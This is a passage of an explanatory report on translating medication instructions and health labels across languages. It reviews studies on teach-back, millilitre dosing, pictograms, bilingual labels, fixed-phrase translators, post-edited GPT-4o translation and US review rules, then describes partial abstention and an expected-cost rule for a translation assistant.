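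Most of those studies measured comprehension, usually by asking people to explain a label or show which pills they would take and when. A few trials of other formats measured behaviour, such as the dose a parent drew up at home. Behaviour is better evidence, because people can repeat an instruction they can't follow. In one of the reviewed studies, 71% of adults with low literacy correctly explained "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 35% could show how many pills to take in a day.

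### Pictograms, demonstration and teach-back

One of the largest reductions in dosing errors came from a 2008 randomised trial of HELPix, a package for parents giving liquid medicine to children. HELPix combined plain-language sheets, pictograms and teach-back. In teach-back, the parent explains the instructions in their own words, and a staff member re-explains anything the parent got wrong, then checks again. In show-back, the parent instead demonstrates a physical task, such as filling a syringe.

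The researchers, led by the paediatrician Shonna Yin, watched parents measure a dose and counted an error if it was off by more than 20%. With daily medicines, 5.4% of the HELPix group made an error, compared with 47.8% of those who had the usual counselling, so HELPix prevented about one error for every two or three parents who received it. With medicines taken only when needed, the figures were 15.6% and 40.0%. These results appear in a review of nine trials by Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*.

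A more recent trial, *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), measured doses at home. It randomly assigned 198 caregivers at a Tennessee hospital to standard counselling, either alone or with extra teaching. The extra teaching used a sheet with a picture of the right syringe and a table of instructions. Staff also demonstrated the dose, then asked caregivers to explain the instructions (teach-back) and demonstrate the dose themselves (show-back). This took about five minutes on average.

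Two to three days later, 151 of the caregivers sent a photograph of the syringe they had filled. In the teaching group, 30.4% had the dose wrong by any amount, compared with 54.2% in the other group. Most errors were small, and only 2.5% of the teaching group and 12.5% of the other group were off by more than 10%.

The largest error in either group was 22.4%, so hardly any of these caregivers made an error by the HELPix trial's definition. One likely reason is that Carroll's team gave every caregiver a suitable syringe, whether or not they received the extra teaching. Caregivers may also have measured more carefully because they knew someone would check the photograph.

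A third trial, from 2020, measured only knowledge. Two to three days after leaving a children's emergency department, 71% of parents who had received similar teaching could identify a safe dose of a common painkiller, compared with 45% after standard care. But the researchers reached only 35 of the 66 parents in the teaching group and 62 of the 83 in the standard-care group. If all the parents they didn't reach had answered wrongly, the rates would have been 38% and 34%.

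Şenol and colleagues rate the evidence on dosing accuracy as moderately certain, but their rating applies to whole packages that include teach-back, not to teach-back alone. In the closest test of teach-back by itself, adding it to a visual guide didn't significantly improve how accurately 85 caregivers measured the right amount of toothpaste for a young child.

The review also includes three trials from 2025 and 2026, on asthma, tooth brushing and diabetes, but none measured medicine doses. In the diabetes trial, teach-back worked better than routine education but not clearly better than a multimedia lesson, so some of teach-back's benefit may come from extra teaching of any kind.

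There is much less evidence on whether these packages work across a language barrier. Only 27 of the 198 caregivers in Carroll's study spoke Spanish, and just eight of them were in the teaching group.

Teach-back also has a problem when the doctor and parent don't share a language, because the doctor can't judge the parent's answer. If an assistant translates the answer, an error could hide a misunderstanding or suggest one that isn't there. Show-back mostly avoids this, since a doctor who knows no Somali can still see whether a syringe contains 5 mL. A parent at home could send a photograph, but a person should check it, because software often misreads small text on curved surfaces, such as syringe markings.

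### Millilitres instead of teaspoons

Parents whose instructions used only millilitres made half as many dosing errors as those who used teaspoon or tablespoon units, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors* (2014). Parents who didn't speak English were among the most likely to make errors. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

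Adding teaspoons in brackets to a translated label seems to encourage parents to use kitchen spoons. Yin and colleagues found that parents had 4.7 times the odds of choosing a non-standard measuring tool when the label gave "teaspoon" alongside millilitres, and 3.3 times with "tsp". The pattern was similar across language groups.

*Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka*, published in February 2026, shows why the measuring tool matters. It found substantial inaccuracies in household spoons, measuring cups and even spoons sold with dose markings.

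When a doctor writes "1 teaspoon", an assistant should ask for the dose in millilitres before translating. It shouldn't convert spoonfuls on a foreign label on its own, because a spoon such as the French *cuillère-mesure*, the measuring spoon that comes with a medicine, may not hold 5 mL.

### When pictures help, and when people misread them

Pictures can help people who can read little or nothing, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In *Can use of pictograms reduce liquid medication administration errors by mothers?*, Patidar, Mathur and Pathak (2021) asked 310 mothers in Ujjain, India, to measure paracetamol twice, first after hearing the instructions and then after hearing them and seeing a drawing of the dose. About a third of the mothers had no more than primary education.

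The abstract gives error rates of 60% to 69% without the drawing and 48% to 59% with it. The results table gives 7% to 13% with the drawing, and the number of mothers in each category supports the table. The abstract's figures match a column that measures improvement, so they are probably not error rates.

Even the table's figures may exaggerate the effect of the pictures. Every mother measured first without the drawing, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

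A 2017 experiment by Yin's group found a smaller effect. Pictograms reduced large overdoses, but there was only a trend towards fewer errors overall, Yin told The Hospitalist.

Rewriting a warning in plain language can improve comprehension more than adding an icon. In a study of 500 adults that Maghroudi and colleagues reviewed, people correctly interpreted 80.3% of standard warnings, 90.6% of those in plain language and 92.1% of those in plain language with an icon. The icon helped more in a study of 132 women that tested a warning about birth defects. Plain language alone raised comprehension from 76% to 79%, and adding an icon raised it to 94%.

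Other studies in the review found that people with limited health literacy often misunderstood icons. For example, a crossed-out pregnant woman could mean that pregnant women must not take the medicine or that the medicine prevents pregnancy. An assistant should therefore never replace a written warning with a picture. Any syringe picture it adds should come from a tested template, because a generated image could show the plunger at the wrong line and cause an overdose.

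### Times of day instead of intervals

The Universal Medication Schedule replaces phrases such as "twice daily" with up to four standard times (morning, noon, evening and bedtime), so the patient no longer has to work out when to take each dose.

In a study of 359 adults, people correctly interpreted 89% of instructions that used times of day, 61% that gave a number of times per day and 53% that gave an interval in hours. Another study, of 395 adults, tested five common instructions:

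| Instruction | Correct, low literacy | Correct, adequate literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet by mouth once each day | 87% | 95% |
| Take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m. | 83% | 91% |
| Take two tablets by mouth twice daily | 71% | 89% |
| Take one teaspoonful by mouth three times daily | 59% | 83% |
| Take one tablet by mouth twice daily for seven days | 52% | 73% |

The instructions differ in more than their timing, so the table can't show how much each change helped. But the last instruction suggests it's worth putting the number of days on its own line.

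Exact times did not improve understanding in every study. In a study of 193 women, 37.5% correctly described how to give a child's medicine labelled "every 12 hours", compared with 37.1% when it was labelled "at 7 am and 7 pm". A pilot trial with 76 hospital patients also found no significant benefit from the Universal Medication Schedule.

Using the same phrases for every medicine could also help people recognize when they can take medicines together. In a study of 464 adults, 79% didn't schedule two medicines for the same times when one label said "every 12 hours" and the other said "twice daily".

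An assistant can't safely convert a dosing interval into times of day by itself. If "every 8 hours" becomes "morning, noon and bedtime", a patient might take the medicine at 8 am, noon and 10 pm. The gaps would be 4, 10 and 10 hours, which may be fine for one drug and dangerous for another. For an outgoing translation, the assistant can suggest times and ask the doctor to approve them. For an incoming translation, it should keep the interval on the label and suggest that the user ask a pharmacist about timing.

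Times of day don't work for medicines that people take only when they need them. A format called Take-Wait-Stop gives the dose, the minimum gap and the daily limit on separate lines. A label for a painkiller might read:

- Take: 1 or 2 pills
- Wait: at least 4 hours between doses
- Stop: after 6 pills in one day

In a test with 87 adults, 14.0% of those who saw this label showed that they would take more than the daily limit, compared with 31.8% of those who saw a standard one. The label didn't reduce the share who would leave too little time between doses, which was 23.3% with this label and 20.5% with the standard one. The participants used beads and an imaginary prescription, so the test measured comprehension.

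### Instructions translated in advance

Standardized phrases are also easier to translate safely, because human translators can do the work once and pharmacies can reuse it. In a 2012 experiment, Stacy Bailey and colleagues tested such phrases with 202 adults who had limited English and spoke one of five other languages. The researchers randomly gave each participant either standard instructions or a new version that used times of day, simple words and numerals in their own language. Participants then placed pills in a tray to show when they would take them.

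Maghroudi and colleagues found that people who received the new labels understood them correctly about 25% more often (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%). They were also better at combining five medicines into a daily schedule. The new labels had several features, so the experiment can't show which of them helped, and it didn't track how participants took medicines at home.

A larger trial in Virginia tested similar labels in daily life with 845 English- or Spanish-speaking patients who had diabetes or high blood pressure. After nine months, 85.9% of those with the new labels could correctly say how to take their medicines, compared with 77.4% of those with standard ones. The new labels didn't improve how regularly patients took their medicines.

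The new labels clearly helped English speakers, whose odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times as high with them. Among Spanish speakers, the odds were 1.2 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.2, so the labels may not have helped them. Most of the prescriptions were refills, and patients may have kept following old habits. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a format will work equally well in translation.

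The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes 15 of these phrases in Chinese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese in *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*. Researchers tested them with speakers who had limited English. "Take 1 pill at bedtime" is *Tome 1 pastilla a la hora de acostarse* in Spanish. AHRQ still tells pharmacists to confirm that a translation is suitable for the patient before they print it.

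A feature can disappear in translation. Where the English phrases use the numeral "1", the Chinese phrases use the character 一. A Chinese reader will understand it, but an English-speaking pharmacist can no longer check the dose by looking for the digit.

All 15 phrases are for one, two or three pills. None covers half a pill, a liquid or a medicine taken only when needed.

New York City and State passed rules between 2008 and 2012 requiring pharmacy chains to provide translated labels. *Assessing the Impact of Language Access Regulations* finds, from surveys of pharmacists, that more chains were printing them in 2015 than in 2006. A patient who asks an assistant to translate an English label may therefore be able to get a translated one from the pharmacy.

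### Keeping the original beside the translation

A label in a second language can be very hard to understand, even for people who have lived with that language for years. Researchers in the Netherlands tested five standard instructions on 691 immigrants from Turkey, Iran and the Antilles. Fewer than 8% understood a warning to avoid sunlight, and fewer than 25% understood an instruction to take a medicine with water and not milk.

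A bilingual label gives the patient a version they can read and keeps the original for the pharmacist, a doctor or a relative who speaks both languages. The patient can also compare the numbers in the two versions. Evidence that bilingual labels improve understanding is limited. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* found only one study that tested bilingual text, in which comprehension improved considerably, especially among people who didn't speak English.

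In *Provision of Bilingual Dispensing Labels to Non-Native English Speakers*, Herrera, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) used questionnaires to survey 151 British patients when they collected their medicine, and 130 of them again within six weeks. The study was not a randomised trial, and two of the researchers worked for Written Medicine, a company involved in the project.

*Improving Medication Understanding Among Latinos Through Illustrated Medication Lists* (2014) reports a Nashville trial of a medication list that combined bilingual text, pictures and the Universal Medication Schedule. In the trial, 200 Latino patients with diabetes received either this list or a handwritten one in their preferred language. About a week later, they answered questions by phone about their own medicines. The illustrated group averaged 86.4 out of 100 and the other group 76.4, with the biggest improvement in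 knowing how often to take each medicine.

The handwritten list was already in the patient's language, so translation alone can't explain the difference. But patients with the illustrated list didn't report taking their medicines more regularly. Four of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the lists.

A bilingual label should keep its two languages on separate lines. When American labels mixed English and Spanish in one instruction, the English word "once" was read as the Spanish word for eleven. In a study of 511 Saudi patients, Arabic labels with English numerals also caused misunderstandings. An assistant translating into Arabic should write the Arabic line with the numerals the patient normally reads and keep the original numerals in the English line, so that both patient and doctor can check the numbers.

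### Fixed-phrase translators

A fixed-phrase translator matches what the user says to a sentence that humans have already translated, and returns their translation. Older versions were slow because doctors had to search for the sentence in menus or with keywords.

Geneva University Hospitals, where 12% of patients speak no French, and the University of Geneva built BabelDr to make this faster. If a doctor says *Êtes-vous fiévreux ?* ("Are you feverish?"), the system recognises a variant of a stored question and displays the stored version, *Avez-vous de la fièvre ?* ("Do you have a fever?"). Once the doctor has checked it, the patient hears or reads the human translation, *¿Tiene fiebre?*, as the University of Geneva's *BabelDr* describes.

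A doctor using Google Translate can't read the output, so can't spot a translation error. With BabelDr, the most likely error is a wrong match, which the doctor can see in French before the patient hears anything. If the match is right, the translation should be too, provided the human translators translated it correctly. The University of Geneva's *Development of a Speech Translator for Medical Use* describes BabelDr's coverage as limited but highly reliable. BabelDr can also handle uncommon pairs such as French and Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, because human translators can add a language without the huge amount of text that a neural system needs.

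In comparisons, doctors and patients have tended to prefer fixed-phrase translators to Google Translate. In another comparison, doctors collected most of the information they needed faster and more easily with BabelDr than with MediBabble, a phrase translator without speech recognition. Neither finding shows that patients were harmed less.

A fixed-phrase translator can't translate a question that matches none of its stored sentences, so the doctor has to rephrase the question, do without it or find an interpreter. A near match is more dangerous. Suppose the doctor asks, "Does your chest hurt when you climb stairs?" and the closest stored question is "Does your chest hurt?" A hurried doctor might accept the stored question, and the patient's "no" could mean only that their chest doesn't hurt at the moment.

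An assistant could combine the two methods by looking for an approved phrase first. The abbreviation "1 tab PO qhs" means one tablet by mouth at bedtime, which matches a phrase in the AHRQ set exactly. "Half a tablet at bedtime" matches none of them, and the assistant must not substitute the closest phrase, which is for one pill. It should tell the doctor that the line has no approved translation and mark any translation of its own as unapproved.

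### Official wording for chemicals and pesticides

EU law sets the wording of chemical hazard statements in every official EU language, and each statement has a code. H301, for example, is "Toxic if swallowed" in English and *Giftig bei Verschlucken* in German. If a German label includes the code, an assistant can look up the official statement in the reader's language instead of translating the German. If the label has only the text, the assistant can match it to the official list and show the code.

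The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a guide to translating pesticide labels into Spanish, and a 2022 law is gradually requiring Spanish safety text on those labels. When an American label contains a sentence from the guide, the assistant should use the guide's Spanish instead of writing its own.

Both sources cover standard warnings better than instructions for a particular product, such as how much to dilute it. Official wording can also be hard to understand. In one of the studies Maghroudi and colleagues reviewed, 91% of patients with low literacy had difficulty with "For external use only". An assistant should therefore keep the official sentence and add a plain explanation below it, such as "Use only on your skin. Do not swallow."

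### Allergy cards

An allergy card is a set of fixed phrases that a traveller shows to restaurant staff. It names the foods she can't eat and asks the kitchen to keep them out of her meal. Because she can't read the translation, it should come from a qualified translator or an allergy organisation.

No published trial appears to have tested whether these cards prevent reactions. The case for them is that most of the holiday reactions in the Irish study of children involved hotel or restaurant food, which usually has no label. Even with a perfect card, she may not know whether the waiter passed it to the kitchen, or whether the cook knows what is in a ready-made sauce.

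If an assistant has to write an allergy card itself, it should name each food instead of relying on a category. A French card for someone allergic to all tree nuts should list almonds, hazelnuts, walnuts, cashews and the rest, because a cook could take *noix* to mean only walnuts. The card can also ask staff to point to "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so the diner doesn't need to translate the reply. If the answer is "I don't know", the diner should order something else.

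### Reformatting a dose instruction

Suppose a doctor types "Amox 250/5, 5 mL PO BID x7d" for a child whose parents read only Spanish. The assistant first writes it out in full: amoxicillin liquid with 250 mg in every 5 mL, and 5 mL by mouth twice a day for 7 days. It asks the doctor to confirm this and whether "morning and bedtime" is suitable for the two doses.

After the doctor agrees, the assistant could return this, with the original line above it:

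| English | Spanish |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin liquid, 250 mg in 5 mL | Amoxicillin (amoxicilina) líquida, 250 mg en 5 mL |
| Give 5 mL by mouth in the morning. | Dé 5 mL por la boca por la mañana. |
| Give 5 mL by mouth at bedtime. | Dé 5 mL por la boca a la hora de acostarse. |
| Do this every day for 7 days. | Haga esto todos los días durante 7 días. |
| Measure each dose with the syringe marked in mL. | Mida cada dosis con la jeringa marcada en mL. |
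| Show me one dose in the syringe. How many times a day will you give it? | Muéstreme una dosis en la jeringa. ¿Cuántas veces al día la dará? |

The phrases for morning and bedtime come from the AHRQ set. That set has no instructions for liquids, so the dosing lines are new translations and still need checking.

The last line is a request for a filled syringe and a number because the doctor can check both without knowing Spanish. "Do you understand?" would be a poor substitute because a parent who has misunderstood may sincerely answer yes.

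The evidence for these features varies a good deal:

| Feature | Evidence | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the dose and explaining it back | Randomised trials, but only as part of larger packages | Doses that parents measured |
| Millilitres without teaspoons | An observational study of errors and a study of which tools parents chose | Dosing errors and choice of tool |
| Times of day | Randomised trials with mixed results, including no clear benefit for Spanish speakers in daily life | Mostly comprehension |
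| Numerals | Trials that changed several features at once | Comprehension |
| One action per line | Comparisons of different labels, and trials that changed several features at once | Comprehension |
| English beside the Spanish | One study of bilingual text, and a trial that also added pictures and a schedule | Comprehension |

None of these studies tested an AI assistant's replies, and in the trials that reduced dosing errors, a person taught the parent face to face. If the parent answers "3 times" or fills the syringe to the wrong line, the assistant should alert the doctor, explain that instruction again in different words and repeat the question. A second wrong answer is a good reason to call an interpreter.

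## Withholding a translation and handing it to a human translator

Declining to translate a text makes the user safer only if it leads them to someone who can translate it better. The assistant avoids making a mistake itself, but the user still can't read the text. They may find an interpreter, or they may ask a relative, guess, or paste the text into another app that will translate it.

### What happens to patients without a translation

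Elaine Khoong, whose team tested Google Translate in 2019, described a patient who went home from hospital with a collar for an injured neck but didn't know to wear it. The patient later turned up holding the collar and the English instructions, asking what the instructions meant, according to Kurtzman. With even a clumsy translation, the patient would probably have worn the collar.

In a survey by the health research organisation KFF, 30% of adults with limited English reported difficulty understanding a health worker's instructions in the previous three years, and 27% reported difficulty filling a prescription or understanding how to use it (*Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*, 2025).

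It is harder to say how many of them come to harm. According to a US civil rights report quoted by HEAL Security, medical care harmed children twice as often if their parents had limited English. But these families also tend to have lower incomes and worse insurance, and the comparison covers all medical care, so it doesn't show how many injuries or return visits a written translation would have prevented.

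Martos and colleagues note that professional translation, the obvious remedy, usually takes days, and until then the patient has nothing to read.

### A linguist corrects GPT-4o

Post-editing is a compromise in which a machine writes the first draft and a qualified translator corrects it. Brewster and colleagues tested it in a 2025 study with 20 discharge instructions that doctors had written for patients at a children's hospital. The texts averaged 75 words and had roughly a late-secondary-school reading level.

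In December 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o a short prompt and kept its first translation of each text into six languages. Professional linguists at a commercial translation company then corrected those drafts, while other linguists there translated the same texts from scratch. Bilingual raters (12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers) scored all three versions without knowing which was which.

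On its own, GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali, somewhat better in Chinese and Arabic, and about as well as the professionals in Bengali and Spanish. Post-editing closed most of the gap. In Armenian, it raised the average overall quality score from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for professional translation.

| Language | Overall quality of post-edited version, compared with professional | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
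|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| All six | | 7.1 | 16.8 |

Raters preferred the post-edited translation 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4% of the time. They favored the professional translation only in Somali, by 42.5% to 38.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

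Post-editing saved little time in Armenian, presumably because the drafts needed so much correction. GPT-4o's Somali was also poor, yet correcting it took less than half as long as correcting its good Spanish. The post-edited Somali scored lower than the professional version for adequacy and fluency, though not for meaning or severity. The Somali linguists may have accepted too much of the draft. A hospital that sees very quick edits in a language the model handles badly should ask a second translator to check them.

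The times cover only the linguists' work, not queues or administration. If working time is proportional to text length, a 243-word set of instructions, the median in the Seattle trial, would take about 55 minutes to translate from scratch and 23 minutes to post-edit. Most of a wait of several days must therefore be queueing and paperwork. Post-editing won't get the instructions to a patient before discharge unless the hospital also has a translator ready to start.

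The study used just 20 texts, one model and one translation company, and the raters agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian. It also reports average scores, which can't show how many post-edited instructions still contained a dangerous error. The study is good evidence that a linguist can repair a machine draft, but weaker evidence that every repaired draft is safe.

### The US rule on human review

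American hospitals can't legally treat the human translator as optional. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including on the basis of national origin, which can cover language. Its current regulations date from 2024.

*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". An instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" would easily qualify for review.

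A qualified translator must write both languages proficiently, know the specialised vocabulary, and work accurately, impartially and confidentially, according to Youdelman and de Kervor's *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (2025). A bilingual doctor who glances over a Spanish translation may not meet that standard.

The clause mentions only review, but a translator who found an error and left it in would hardly satisfy the separate requirement that language help be accurate. According to an earlier explanation of the health department's rules, quoted by Slator, the translator had to check the machine's output for accuracy and edit it as needed, which is post-editing.

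Language help must also be timely and free, so a hospital that sends an accurate translation four days after discharge may have broken the rule too.

If someone's safety is in immediate danger, the regulations let a hospital use an unqualified adult, or even a child, as an interpreter until a qualified one arrives to confirm or add to the first interpretation. The machine translation clause has no such exception.

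### Whom the rule binds

The rule applies to "covered entities", which Youdelman and de Kervor say include virtually everyone operating in the US health system. Their list includes any hospital, clinic, doctor's office, insurer or state health agency that receives federal funds.

The review requirement doesn't protect a consumer who uses an assistant alone. If a doctor at a covered hospital pastes discharge instructions into ChatGPT and prints the Somali translation for a parent, a qualified translator must review it because the hospital has used machine translation. If the parent takes the English page home and pastes the same text into the same assistant, nobody has to review the translation. The parent isn't a covered entity, and a software company wouldn't normally become one just because a patient used its product.

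A translate button in a hospital's own patient portal would probably count as the hospital using machine translation, since the hospital supplies it. Patients can turn down the hospital's help and use their own phones. But the hospital can't make patients provide their own interpreter, so telling them to use an app doesn't fulfil its duty to provide a qualified interpreter.

An assistant often can't tell whether it is working for a hospital. If a user writes like a clinician preparing a handout, the assistant should say that US health providers need a qualified translator to review the translation. It should also offer the draft with each English line beside its translation to make review easier.

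### Changes to federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that had required federal agencies to provide access in other languages. The Justice Department then told agencies to consider offering services only in English and to use AI and machine translation to cut costs, according to Family Voices' *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025). The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the 2025 order and the guidance bind federal agencies but don't change the duties of hospitals and clinics.

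In October 2025, a court struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations on gender identity. The rest remain in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the same month that it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination. The machine translation clause was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026.

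Three days later, HHS narrowed a different set of rules, those under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It will no longer hold organisations liable under those rules for policies that discriminate in effect but not by intent. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, says the change is limited to Title VI.

The duty to have a human review the translation therefore appears to have still been in force in late 2026, but its enforcement is less certain. KFF warned in 2025 that the Justice Department's narrower reading of civil rights law could weaken accountability for language access, even where the legal duty remains.

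### Should hospitals use machine translation at all?

Khoong's group and Breena Taira's group both tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions, and they gave doctors nearly opposite advice. Khoong said her team "cautiously" supported its use and called it "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". In *Google Translate for ED Discharge Instructions ‘Not Ready for Prime Time’* (2021), Taira said the tool wasn't ready for the emergency department.

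Their practical recommendations differ less than that suggests. Khoong's team wants an interpreter to explain the instructions, by phone or video if necessary, while the patient follows the machine translation on paper or a screen and points out anything confusing. The patient takes home both the machine translation and the English. If the hospital has no certified translator for the written instructions, Taira would have the doctor write them in English and a certified interpreter explain them aloud at the bedside. The patient then takes home only the English.

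Khoong and Taira disagree about that extra page because Khoong compares it with giving the patient nothing readable, as with the patient with the collar, while Taira compares it with an accurate spoken explanation. A wrong page could contradict that explanation once the patient is home.

Taira's comparison is reasonable when an interpreter comes. K. Casey Lion, who also worked on the Seattle trial, and her colleagues recorded 50 visits to a children's emergency department and analysed 312 communications. Staff used professional interpreters for 36% of communications overall, and for 89% of those taking a medical history but only 8% of those giving medicines. The hospital was strongly committed to language access and the staff knew they were on camera, so ordinary practice may be worse.

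Both recommendations depend on an interpreter. Without one, the patient goes home with an English page and no explanation under Taira's recommendation, or with a translation that nobody has checked under Khoong's.

An interpreter on the phone can also miss things. In a study of 15 emergency patients, nine of whom had limited English, phone interpreters missed some information because they couldn't see the room, and some had trouble with the names of local clinics. A written page helps because the patient can see the clinic's name and phone number. Without one, the patient has to remember the explanation later, however good it was.

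The two groups also seem to differ on relatives, but they describe different tasks. Khoong's team hopes that English-speaking family or friends will compare the two written versions. Taira once overheard a relative interpret "You have a problem with your liver" as a problem with the kidney. Comparing two pages at home is easier than interpreting on the spot, and a relative who notices that the versions disagree can phone the hospital without knowing which is right.

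Both positions rest on tests of older software. For Spanish, newer results mostly favour Khoong's position, since reviewers accepted all 100 instructions translated by Claude Sonnet 3.5. Taira's has recent support for some other languages. Jue (2026), an emergency doctor in Seattle, worked with her hospital's translators on a small test of ChatGPT and Google Translate. The translators had to work out what the machine's output meant without seeing the English. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, both tools produced nonsense phrases and invented words. Jue doesn't give error counts or say which version of ChatGPT she used, so the test can't show how common these failures are now.

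She recommends that doctors either go through the instructions with a qualified interpreter in front of the patient or send them to professional translators. For Spanish, adding a machine translation to the interpreter's explanation seems worth the small risk if a qualified translator has reviewed it, as US law requires. For Somali, an unreviewed translation could do more harm than the English alone, because the patient may follow it but would know to ask about a page they can't read.

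### Translating the clear parts and withholding the rest

An assistant that is unsure about part of a page can usually still translate the rest. In this partial abstention, it translates the parts it is confident about, leaves the doubtful dose or term in the original language, marks it as untranslated, and names someone who can translate it.

Suppose a British parent in Spain photographs a bottle of children's medicine, and a crease hides one number. The label says to give 5 mL every so many hours. The assistant could write:

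"I have translated everything except how often to give the medicine. The label says *5 mL cada … horas* (5 mL every … hours), and I can't read the number. You'll need to show the bottle to a pharmacist before you give any. You can ask: *¿Cada cuántas horas debo darle este medicamento?*"

The question is in Spanish because the pharmacist may not speak English. It asks for a number, which the pharmacist can write down.

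If a translation is missing the interval between doses, the assistant has to make the gap conspicuous. If it wrote "Give 5 mL" and explained the missing interval in a note at the end, a tired parent could read the first line and stop. The assistant also should not fill the gap with a typical interval for that kind of medicine.

Outgoing translation needs more care, because the person who reads the warning isn't the person talking to the assistant. Take a doctor who wants these instructions in Somali, and suppose the assistant's checks disagree about the second line:

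| Doctor's English | What goes on the Somali page |
|---|---|
| 1. Wear the collar day and night. | Somali translation |
| 2. Stop taking warfarin until the clinic calls you. | English only, with a marked gap |
| 3. Take all your other medicines as usual. | English only, with a marked gap |
| 4. Come back if your arms feel weak. | Somali translation |

The third line is easy to translate, but its meaning depends on the second. A patient who could read only "take all your other medicines as usual" might go on taking warfarin, a blood thinner, because the instruction to stop it was in the line they couldn't read. Before withholding a line, an assistant should check for others whose meaning depends on it and withhold those too.

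The assistant should tell the doctor, in English, that lines 2 and 3 aren't ready and that the page shouldn't go to the patient until an interpreter or translator has dealt with them. The marked gap is a safeguard in case the doctor prints the page anyway. It needs a short notice in Somali, such as "Ask the staff to explain this line before you leave." A human translator should have prepared this notice in advance, since a mistranslated warning would be useless.

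Who can settle the question depends on what is missing:

| What is in doubt | Whom to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A dose on a pharmacy label | The pharmacy that supplied it | How much, how often and for how many days |
| A medicine bought abroad | A pharmacist in that country, if possible | The active ingredient, strength and dose |
| A line in hospital instructions | The ward or clinic that wrote them, with an interpreter | What the line tells the patient to do |
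| An ingredient that could be an allergen | The manufacturer or importer named on the packet | Whether the food contains that allergen, named exactly |

In the United States, a patient who phones the hospital can ask for a free interpreter. Phone interpreters can mishear names, so the assistant should suggest that the patient spell out the name of the medicine. Any phone number the assistant gives should be copied from the label or the instructions, because a number that a language model generates without a source may be wrong.

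A vague referral such as "consult a professional" doesn't help much. The manufacturer may take days to reply, so the traveller needs to know that she shouldn't eat the food in the meantime. A parent may need an answer tonight, so an open pharmacy is more useful than a translation agency. If someone has already taken a dose that may be wrong and feels ill, the assistant should direct them to emergency help before working on the translation.

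No published trial appears to have tested whether readers handle a partly withheld translation safely. Some may ignore the gap, and others may paste the missing line into another app. The method also depends on the assistant recognising which lines are doubtful, and it may not notice a mistranslation that reads fluently. Withholding individual lines suits a text with one or two uncertain lines. If most of the page is in doubt, the whole page should go to a human translator, because scattered translated lines could mislead the patient about the instructions.

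## Choosing between translating, hedging, asking for an image and abstaining

An assistant can choose between translating, hedging, asking for an image and abstaining by comparing how much each would probably harm or inconvenience the user. A mistranslated dose can do serious harm but may be rare. Asking for another photo delays the user by only a minute or two, but it does so every time. The assistant can compare these outcomes by multiplying how bad each would be for the user by its probability.

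### The expected-cost rule

The comparison needs seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a plain translation contains a harmful error |
| *H* | Harm if the user acts on that error |
| *r* | Share of harmful errors that a hedge lets the user catch |
| *w* | Cost of the hedge, such as reading time, worry and unnecessary checks |
| *a* | Cost to the user of supplying another image |
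| *q* | Chance of a harmful error after the assistant has seen the better image |
| *B* | Cost of having no translation |

The assistant should choose the response with the lowest expected cost:

| Response | Expected cost | Better than a plain translation when |
|---|---|---|
| Translate plainly | *pH* | |
| Hedge | (1 − *r*)*pH* + *w* | *rpH* > *w* |
| Ask for an image | *a* + *qH* | (*p* − *q*)*H* > *a* |
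| Abstain | *B* | *pH* > *B* |

A hedge gives the user a chance to catch an error but doesn't make the translation more accurate, so it's worth adding if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes. Asking for another image improves the translation only if the first image was the problem. If the photo is already sharp, *q* equals *p* and the request wastes the user's time.

The formula for asking assumes that the assistant will translate plainly once it has a better photo. It could still hedge or abstain then, so the loss from asking should be at most *a* + *qH*.

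*B* is rarely zero. It was the risk of a worse injury for the patient who didn't know to wear the neck collar, and it's a few minutes of shopping for a traveller who can buy different biscuits.

All the losses need to be in the same unit. The examples here use minutes of the user's time, so an injury as bad as losing a week counts as about 10,000 minutes. Minutes are a crude measure of injury, but only the ratios between losses affect the choice, so making every loss ten times larger wouldn't change the best response.

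Published tests give *p* for some systems, languages and kinds of text, but those results go out of date quickly. The other values in these examples are illustrative, apart from a rough estimate of *r* from the 2025 experiment by Ki, Duh and Carpuat. In that experiment, the question table cut approvals of unsafe translations from 49% to 31%, so it prevented (49 − 31) ÷ 49, or about 37%, of the mistakes. Error highlights prevented only about 8%.

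Suppose *H* is 10,000 and *w* is 2. If *r* is 0.37, a hedge is worth adding when *p* is above 2 ÷ 3,700, or about 1 in 1,850. If *r* is 0.01, *p* has to be above 1 in 50. If the user has no second way to check the translation, *r* is close to zero and a hedge adds worry without preventing harm.

### Why "avoid" needs less evidence than "safe"

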